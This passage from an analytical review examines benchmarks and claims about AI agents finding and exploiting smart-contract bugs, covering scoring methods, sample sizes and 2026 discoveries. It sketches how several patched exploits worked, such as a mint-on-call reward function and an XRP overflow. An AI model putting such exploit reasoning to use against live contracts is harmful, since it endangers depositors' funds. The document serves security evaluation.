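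A bigger problem is that the test reports were probably much easier to judge than real ones. GPT-5 wrote them to be either right or wrong, while real reports are often partly right. An agent might say that a multiplication rounds incorrectly without working out who gains from it, or name the right function but describe the wrong attack. Real reports also contain many findings, and the judge has to decide whether any of them matches. Peng and colleagues don't report comparing the judges with human auditors on reports from real agents, which would have shown how well the judges handle both difficulties.

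A judge that applies its instructions perfectly can still give credit for a shallow answer if the instructions allow it. *An Effective and Cost-Efficient Agentic Framework for Ethereum Smart Contract Auditing* uses Claude Sonnet 4.5 to judge findings on past attacks, and requires a finding to identify at least the vulnerability's type or its location. Under this rule, an agent could get credit for calling a lender's price oracle manipulable without working out how an attacker would manipulate it. A perfect judge also can't correct errors in the answer key. It would accept a report of the harmless reentrancy in Tempo's pool and give no credit for a real bug that the auditors had missed.

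### Counting the money

Scoring in dollars avoids the need for a judge and rewards an agent for making full use of a bug. In SCONE-bench, Xiao and colleagues argue that a success rate treats two exploits of the same contract as equal even if one takes far more money. In a case called FPC, GPT-5 took $1.12 million and Claude Opus 4.5 took $3.5 million. Opus searched for other places with the same flaw, such as every exchange pool that listed the vulnerable token, and drained those too. Xiao and colleagues add that attackers care about how much they can steal rather than how difficult the bug was, and that policymakers can understand a sum of money more easily than a success rate.

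These are good reasons for using dollars to describe risk, but the total depends on very few cases. The three best models took at most $4.6 million from the 19 recent contracts they exploited, and 92% of it came from FPC and WebKeyDAO. The other 17 contracts produced about $370,000, an average of roughly $22,000 each. Opus 4.5 took $3.7 million from 13 contracts, about 95% of it from FPC. If it had taken only as much from FPC as GPT-5 did, its total from the same 13 contracts would have been about $1.3 million.

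The choice of measure also affects how fast agents seem to improve. According to Xiao and colleagues, the share of recent contracts that agents could exploit rose about 28-fold in a year, from 2% to 56%, while the dollar total from those exploits rose about 920-fold, from $5,000 to $4.6 million. Solving one more case may raise an agent's success rate by a few percentage points, but if that case is FPC, the agent's dollar total can increase many times over.

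The money taken mostly measures the funds at risk. If one copy of a contract holds $1,000 and an identical copy holds $1 million, the same exploit empties both but earns a thousand times as much from the second. The exchange rate matters too, because Xiao and colleagues convert each theft into dollars at the rate on the day of the original attack. CyberChainBench avoids these effects by scoring agents relative to the original attacker's profit, and it still gives them some credit for extracting more from a bug.

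EVMbench's prize-weighted detection score has a similar problem. In the tests by Gao, Zhong and colleagues, DeepSeek V4 Pro in OpenCode found 34 bugs worth $42,671 without skills and 31 bugs worth $2,924 with skills available, a 93% drop in value. The agent opened a skill in only one of the 40 audits, so it probably just happened to miss a few valuable bugs the second time.

### Repeated runs

SCONE-bench counts the best of eight runs. If an agent has a chance p of success on each run, and the runs are independent, its chance of at least one success in eight is:

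1 − (1 − p)⁸

An agent that succeeds 30% of the time on every contract would exploit about 94% of them at least once in eight runs. An agent that always succeeds on 30% of the contracts and never on the rest would still exploit only 30%. The two agents would score about the same with one run per contract, so reporting both the single-run rate and the best-of-eight rate shows whether an agent is unreliable or can't solve most of the cases. But best-of-eight scores can hide differences between strong agents. A third agent that succeeded 60% of the time on every contract would score almost 100%, only slightly more than the first.

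Counting the best of eight runs is fair for exploits, because an attacker can try all eight on a fork and use whichever makes money. It would be misleading for detection, because an auditor with eight different reports and no answer key can't tell which is best, and combining them would also combine their false positives.

The skills experiment gives a rough idea of how much detection scores vary between runs. Three configurations never opened a skill, so the only difference between their two runs was that the agent could see the skills' names and descriptions in the second. Opus 4.8 found 62 bugs in the first run and 64 in the second. DeepSeek V4 Pro went from 34 to 32 in Codex and from 32 to 29 in Claude Code. Peng and colleagues ran most configurations only once, so differences of two or three bugs between those configurations mean very little.

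### Small samples

The choice of cases is a second source of uncertainty. Even an agent that always gave the same answer to the same case would score differently on another set of bugs. A 95% confidence interval describes this uncertainty by giving the range of true success rates that are reasonably compatible with the result, if the cases are independent and typical of the ones we care about.

| Result | Observed rate | 95% interval |
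|---|---|---|
| Park and Gleason, without guidance: 2 of 20 | 10% | 1% to 32% |
| Park and Gleason, with guidance: 14 of 20 | 70% | 46% to 88% |
| SCONE-bench, recent cases: 19 of 34 | 56% | 38% to 73% |

For a result of 2 out of 20, the interval runs from 1.2% to 32%. If the agent's true success rate were 32%, it would succeed on two or fewer of 20 incidents only about 2.5% of the time. If the rate were 1.2%, it would succeed on two or more about 2.5% of the time. So the agent could be almost unable to carry out these attacks, or able to carry out nearly a third of them. The claim that agents could have carried out more than half of 2025's exploits is based on the third row, where the interval extends well below half.

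The intervals don't account for an unrepresentative sample. The true rate with guidance could easily be below 46% on incidents that the guidance wasn't based on.

Independence between attempts matters most for the result of Peng and colleagues, whose five agents failed in all 110 attempts to exploit 22 recent incidents. If the attempts were independent, the 95% interval for the success rate would run from zero to about 3%. But all five agents attempted each incident, and they may all fail for the same reason, such as an attack requiring a token that is hard to obtain. In that case, the fifth failure adds very little information to the first. Treating each incident as one trial gives 0 successes out of 22 and an interval from zero to about 15%.

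The agents used different models, but two were Claude models in the same scaffold, so the right upper limit is probably between 3% and 15%. All five agents also shared one test environment. If a fault there caused the failures, testing more agents or incidents wouldn't have revealed it.

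## What newly discovered bugs prove

No answer key contains a bug that nobody has reported, so an agent that finds one can't have looked up the answer or benefited from a wrong label. Security firms and AI developers often announce such discoveries, and readers tend to draw a conclusion from them in something like these steps:

1. The agent found a bug that nobody had reported.
2. So it didn't recall the answer.
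3. So it worked out the bug by reasoning about the contract.
4. So it can find complex bugs.

### New bugs of old types

The inference from 1 to 2 mostly holds. The main exception is copied code. Developers often reuse existing contracts, so a bug that is new at one address may already be well documented at another.

The inference from statement 2 to statement 3 is much weaker, because new contracts often contain old types of bug. If an agent finds a missing check like SafeMoon's in a token deployed tomorrow, the first two statements are true, but the agent may only have recognised a familiar type of bug.

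A newly discovered bug can be of a known kind. *LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security* (2026), a survey, defines "zero-day discovery" as finding previously unknown vulnerabilities in realistic settings, "as opposed to classification of known weakness patterns". But a missing check in a new token, for example, would be a previously unknown vulnerability that follows a known pattern.

An agent can also find a new bug because it searched more thoroughly than others did. PentesterLab (2026) describes an experiment by Eddie Zhang on a then-unpublished bug in phpIPAM, a web application. An autonomous agent missed the bug after almost 12 hours and 60 million tokens, and frontier models found it inconsistently. A local model with a much simpler scaffold found it every time, because the scaffold took the model through the code file by file.

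Even if an agent found a bug by reasoning, the bug may have been simple. A single discovery shows that an agent can find such a bug, but not how often it would find similar ones.

### Anthropic's scan of 2,849 contracts

The best-documented search for new smart-contract bugs is part of the SCONE-bench project. On 3 October 2025, Xiao and colleagues ran agents based on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 on live contracts with no known vulnerabilities, using mainnet forks. They chose the contracts by applying a series of filters:

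| Filter | Contracts left |
|---|---|
| Deployed on Binance Smart Chain between 1 April and 1 October 2025 | 9,437,874 |
| Follows the standard interface for tokens (ERC-20) | 73,542 |
| Traded at least once in September | 39,000 |
| Published source code | 23,500 |
| At least $1,000 available for trading on exchanges | 2,849 |

The filters selected tokens no more than about six months old, some with very little money behind them. The token filter probably removed the core contracts of many lenders and exchanges, where one would expect most economic exploits. Many of the remaining projects were probably too small to pay for an audit.

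Each agent had one attempt per contract, and both found the same two bugs. One was in a token that gives its holders a share of every transaction. The developers had added a public function to calculate a user's reward, but each call also credited the caller with extra tokens. They had left out the keyword `view`, which marks a function as read-only. Solidity's compiler rejects a `view` function that changes stored data, so the keyword would have exposed the mistake before deployment.

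The agent called the function repeatedly and sold the tokens for about $2,500. The economics are much simpler than in the earlier lending example. The attacker doesn't need a loan, and there is no minimum size below which the attack loses money. In a pool like the one in that example, an attacker who creates and sells nine times as many tokens as the pool holds takes 90% of its BNB, ignoring fees. Selling more tokens always brings in more money, although eventually another call costs more in processing fees than it earns. The agent did have to notice that a function meant for calculation also changed balances, so it can't have relied only on the function's apparent purpose.

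The other bug was in a service for launching tokens. The service collects trading fees and shares them with a beneficiary the token's creator chooses. If the creator hadn't chosen one, the contract let any caller name an address and withdraw that share of the fees. The contract lacked a permission check, and an attacker could exploit this without knowing anything about the token's price.

Both bugs were real. An anonymous ethical hacker rescued the money that the calculator bug put at risk and returned it to its owners. An attacker exploited the fee bug four days after the agents found it and took about $1,000. These events are better confirmation than many benchmark labels have, but they also suggest that the bugs weren't especially hard for people to find.

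### Cost and missed bugs

The two exploits earned $3,694 in simulation, and running GPT-5 on all 2,849 contracts cost $3,476, or $1.22 per contract. That leaves a profit of $218. Xiao and colleagues conclude that profitable autonomous exploitation is "technically feasible", and in this narrow sense it is. But the profit excludes the researchers' time and the cost of running Sonnet 4.5, and GPT-5 would have made a loss if it had missed either bug. If scans of this size find two bugs on average, about one scan in seven would find none.

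Nobody knows how many bugs the agents missed. Ecologists face a similar problem when they count animals, and they sometimes solve it by catching a sample twice. If one agent finds a bugs, another finds b, and c of these are the same, the estimated total is:

a·b / c

Here the formula gives 2 × 2 / 2 = 2, which would mean the agents missed nothing. But the formula assumes that the agents search independently and that every bug is equally easy to find. If both agents can find missing checks and neither can find a profitable rounding error, they will agree perfectly no matter how many rounding errors there are. Agreement between similar agents is therefore very weak evidence about the complex bugs. A tester could estimate the minimum number of missed bugs by checking which of the 2,849 contracts attackers have exploited since.

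Later papers don't always mention how little the scan found. Huang, Ji and colleagues cite SCONE-bench and EVMbench as showing that agents can discover and exploit "previously unknown zero-day vulnerabilities". This is accurate, but EVMbench uses bugs that auditors had already found, so the only support for the claim comes from the calculator and fee-withdrawal bugs.

### What would be stronger evidence

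A newly discovered bug is stronger evidence of an AI's ability if the code has run for years, protects a lot of money and has been through several audits, because someone would probably have found an easy bug already. OpenAI notes that many widely used contracts get much more scrutiny than those in EVMbench and may be harder to exploit.

Someone without a stake in the agent should confirm the bug, ideally by running the exploit. OpenZeppelin asks for reproducible proofs of concept in future benchmarks, and the same standard makes sense for discoveries. The people running the agent should also report every attempt, including projects where it found nothing and bug reports that turned out to be wrong. Otherwise a firm could search 500 projects, announce its one success and appear to have a very capable agent.

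The help people gave the agent also matters. A researcher who chooses the right file and tells the agent what sort of flaw to look for has done much of the search. For each bug, the developers should explain what the agent had to understand to find it, because a missing check and a subtle economic exploit each add one to a count of new bugs. Giving human auditors the same code and a similar amount of time would show whether the bug was hard to find or nobody had looked.

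### Discoveries in blockchain software

The most impressive finds of 2026 are in the software that runs blockchains. This software is different from a smart contract but has often had more scrutiny. The Block's *XRP Ledger patches decade-old bug that could have minted trillions of XRP* (2026) reports a flaw that had been in the XRP Ledger's payment engine since 2015. Veria Labs, a security firm, says its AI agent found the flaw and built a working exploit. The project's developers confirmed the flaw, and Veria says the company Ripple paid the top bounty of $250,000.

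The flaw was an arithmetic overflow, one of the known defect types described at the start. In a simplified ledger whose totals can't exceed 255, 256 becomes 0. If a buyer accepts two offers in one payment, each asking for 128 units, the ledger pays each seller 128 but calculates the buyer's bill as 0, which creates 256 units from nothing. A separate check is supposed to catch newly created money, but it adds up the balances in much the same way and also gets 0. On the real ledger, an attack needed a few hundred accounts, each offering a tiny fraction of a token for an enormous amount of XRP. Veria calculates that one transaction could have created 18 trillion XRP, or 184 times the total supply.

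Veria suspects that people missed the flaw because it combines two bugs that would each be minor alone. An agent could flag both overflows by matching patterns, but it would still have to see that one disables the protection against the other, and invent offers that no real trader would make. If the agent did this without help, that is good evidence of multi-step reasoning. But that account comes from Veria, which benefits from it. We also can't tell from one success how many other projects the agent searched.

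A flaw in Batch, a planned feature of the same ledger, is weaker evidence. XRPL Labs' *Vulnerability Disclosure Report* (2026) credits the discovery to the researcher Pranamya Keshkamat and to Apex, an AI tool made by the security company Cantina. Batch lets several accounts combine their transactions, and a loop checks that each account has signed. When the loop reached a valid signature from an account that didn't exist yet, it stopped and accepted all the remaining signatures. An attacker could put a new account first and a forged signature from the victim second. Ripple's engineers confirmed the bug with their own proof of concept. However, Batch wasn't active yet, so attackers had no money to gain by studying it, and the joint credit doesn't show how much of the work the tool did.

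The human role is clearer in the discovery of a flaw in Zcash, a cryptocurrency that can hide the details of payments. According to Unchained's *AI assisted audit uncovers critical Zcash Orchard vulnerability*, the nonprofit Shielded Labs hired the security engineer Taylor Hornby in April 2026 to review the protocol. On 29 May, Hornby found a bug, live since May 2022, that would have let an attacker create unlimited counterfeit coins undetected. Hornby used Claude Opus 4.8, which Anthropic had released the day before, with a custom auditing scaffold, and wrote an exploit that worked in a local test.

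The timing suggests that the new model helped, but Hornby had also spent weeks learning the code by then. Blockhead's *Zcash founder discloses critical Orchard forgery flaw fixed by emergency hard fork* (2026) describes the work as a "highly targeted review" of one component. Schneier on Security's *Critical Zcash Vulnerability Found and Fixed* adds that the Zcash team had hired Hornby to look for this kind of issue. The discovery is strong evidence that an expert with a current model can find a serious bug that other experts had missed for four years, but weaker evidence about what the model would have found if someone had just asked it to look for bugs in Zcash.

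### Discoveries in smart contracts

Liang and colleagues, who built EvoPoC, tried it on projects in the bug-bounty programme of a company called Secure3. They report 21 new bugs in five projects, of which developers fixed ten and acknowledged six. The 16 confirmed bugs earned $2,900 in total, or about $181 each. Unlike most such claims, this one comes with a description of every confirmed bug, so it is possible to sort them by type:

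| Type of flaw | Confirmed bugs |
|---|---|
| Missing check, such as a signature or a guard on initial setup | 5 |
| Reentrancy | 2 |
| Rounding | 2 |
| Wrong accounting for tokens that charge a transfer fee | 2 |
| Other, such as predictable random numbers | 5 |

Most of the newly discovered bugs are new instances of known types. The two fee-accounting bugs come closest to involving protocol economics. Both were in a portal run by zkLink, where users deposit a token and receive the same number of substitute tokens, which they can later exchange back. Suppose the deposited token charges a 10% fee on every transfer. A user sends 100, the portal receives 90, and it still issues 100 substitutes. If the user exchanges them back, the portal sends out 100 and ends up 10 short. The user also loses 10, because the token charges its fee again when the portal sends the tokens back.

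To find this bug, an agent has to connect the portal's accounts with the behaviour of a token defined elsewhere. Liang and colleagues say this is hard for a language model, which is plausible. But EvoPoC's library already had entries for tokens that charge fees and for contracts that wrongly assume they will receive the full amount, so the system matched a known flaw to a new contract.

Liang and colleagues also say that the discoveries helped secure $70.6 million, which is roughly all the money in four of the projects. About $32 million of it was in Cooking City, whose developers had acknowledged its three confirmed bugs but not fixed them. The only two high-severity bugs were in Aki Protocol, which held about $128,000.

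Audit contests allow AI tools to be compared with people on the same code. *An Effective and Cost-Efficient Agentic Framework for Ethereum Smart Contract Auditing* describes Heimdallr, a tool its developers entered in three live contests on the platform Sherlock. It produced 131 possible bugs. Only one contest had final results, and there the developers submitted only the finding with the highest confidence, a lack of input checks that let an attacker bypass a permission check. The judges confirmed it as high severity, which put Heimdallr about 19th among 548 contestants. One good finding was enough to beat most of the field, but the rank does not reflect the findings the developers held back.

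The developers also report three critical bugs in an unnamed protocol holding more than $400 million. The bugs involved reentrancy across contracts and mishandled tokens, and the protocol's team confirmed and fixed them before an upgrade. In work with an audit firm, Heimdallr found four medium-severity bugs that human reviewers had missed in a preliminary review. One concerned the bonus paid in liquidations, which Heimdallr tested by simulating a sandwich attack. Of all its finds, this one has the most to do with economics, but outsiders can't check either project. The developers concede that Heimdallr may miss entirely new kinds of attack that aren't in its knowledge base.

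They also count Heimdallr's success on 17 of 20 past attacks as evidence that it can identify zero-days, because the attacks happened after June 2025. But Heimdallr can search the web for related vulnerabilities while it works, so it could have found accounts of those attacks unless its search was turned off.

Other vendors report opposite results. Cecuro (2026), which sells its own AI security platform, ran Claude Code with Opus 4.6 on three live contests, without special tools or prompts, and reports that none of the 93 findings was valid. The same model found nearly half of EVMbench's bugs when Peng and colleagues tested it. The model may have memorised audit reports describing EVMbench's bugs, or the contests may have had harder code or a stricter standard for valid findings. Cecuro also has an interest in showing that general-purpose agents do badly. The audit firm Zellic's *Introducing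 V12* claims that the firm's AI auditor made 39 findings in live audits, contests and deployed contracts, and that it matches or exceeds most junior auditors. The count is hard to interpret without the number of false reports and the time spent.

AI developers have published much larger counts of new bugs in ordinary software. Anthropic says that Claude Mythos Preview found thousands of zero-days, including some in every major operating system and web browser, and found nearly all of them without human direction. Operating systems are complex and well tested, so the result suggests that recent models can find difficult bugs. It doesn't show whether they can work out how someone could profit from a lending protocol's rules. No AI developer seems to have published a comparable search of smart contracts in 2026.

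Counts of new bugs are also hard to compare between models, because once developers fix the bugs that one model finds, the next model has to search different code. As Cheng and colleagues explain, Anthropic first measured Mythos Preview by having it look for zero-days. Their later tests, such as the updated SCONE-bench, use a fixed set of known bugs, which makes models easier to compare but brings back the risk of memorisation.

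### Did AI drive the attacks of 2026?

zkSecurity, a firm that sells audits, writes that attackers now have "a much higher throughput" and that most audits from three years ago are almost worthless. If so, one would expect more attacks on decentralised finance, and it is tempting to treat the attacks of 2026 as a measure of what AI agents can do.

A blockchain records what an attacker did but not how the attacker found the bug. The attacker's own contract is compiled code, without the comments or variable names that might hint at who or what wrote it. In Anthropic's scan, for example, two AI agents found the fee bug four days before somebody exploited it. That person may have found it with an agent, a conventional scanner or patient manual work, and the transactions would look much the same.

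Attacks can also increase for reasons unrelated to bug-finding, such as protocols holding more money or criminals stealing more keys. In Ng's (2026) article *AI is driving a flood of crypto bug reports*, Mike Blank of the blockchain company R3 predicts a sharp rise in hacks in 2027. But he worries most about protocols where "a stolen key can drain everything", and stealing a key doesn't require a flaw in the contract.

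Attackers can also learn about bugs from the fixes. The XRP Ledger's developers withheld the source code of their patch for about two weeks, and one of their engineers said that otherwise people would have reverse-engineered it immediately. An agent that helps an attacker reverse-engineer a patch starts with the bug's location, much like an agent given a hint in a benchmark.

Bug-bounty platforms provide better evidence that people are using AI to look for bugs. Ng reports that HackenProof received about 6,100 submissions a month in the third quarter of 2026, 2.4 times as many as in December. Submissions to Immunefi, another platform, rose 136% in the first nine months of 2026 compared with the year before. Several platforms date the surge to February, when more capable models such as Claude Opus 4.6 came out. More submissions describe genuine bugs, but many more are invalid or duplicates.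 Firedancer's developers, who make software for the Solana blockchain, now require researchers to destroy one SOL, Solana's currency, for each report they want considered for a bounty.

Attackers are probably using the same tools. But cheaper searching could produce many more attacks even if the models don't get better at economic reasoning. GPT-5's scan cost about $1,738 per bug, so an attacker with the same costs and success rate would need to steal more than that per vulnerable contract to profit. Xiao and colleagues found that the number of tokens needed for a successful exploit fell by about 70% over four generations of Claude models. If the cost of failed attempts fell by the same proportion, the break-even point would drop to about $520, and many small contracts with missing checks would become worth attacking.

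A rise in attacks on small, obscure contracts would therefore fit with cheaper pattern matching. A rise in unfamiliar economic exploits against well-audited protocols would be more interesting, but skilled people carried out such attacks before agents could. To attribute one to an agent, investigators would need records such as the attacker's files or the AI provider's logs. They would also need to determine from those records whether the agent devised the plan or only wrote the code for the attacker's plan.
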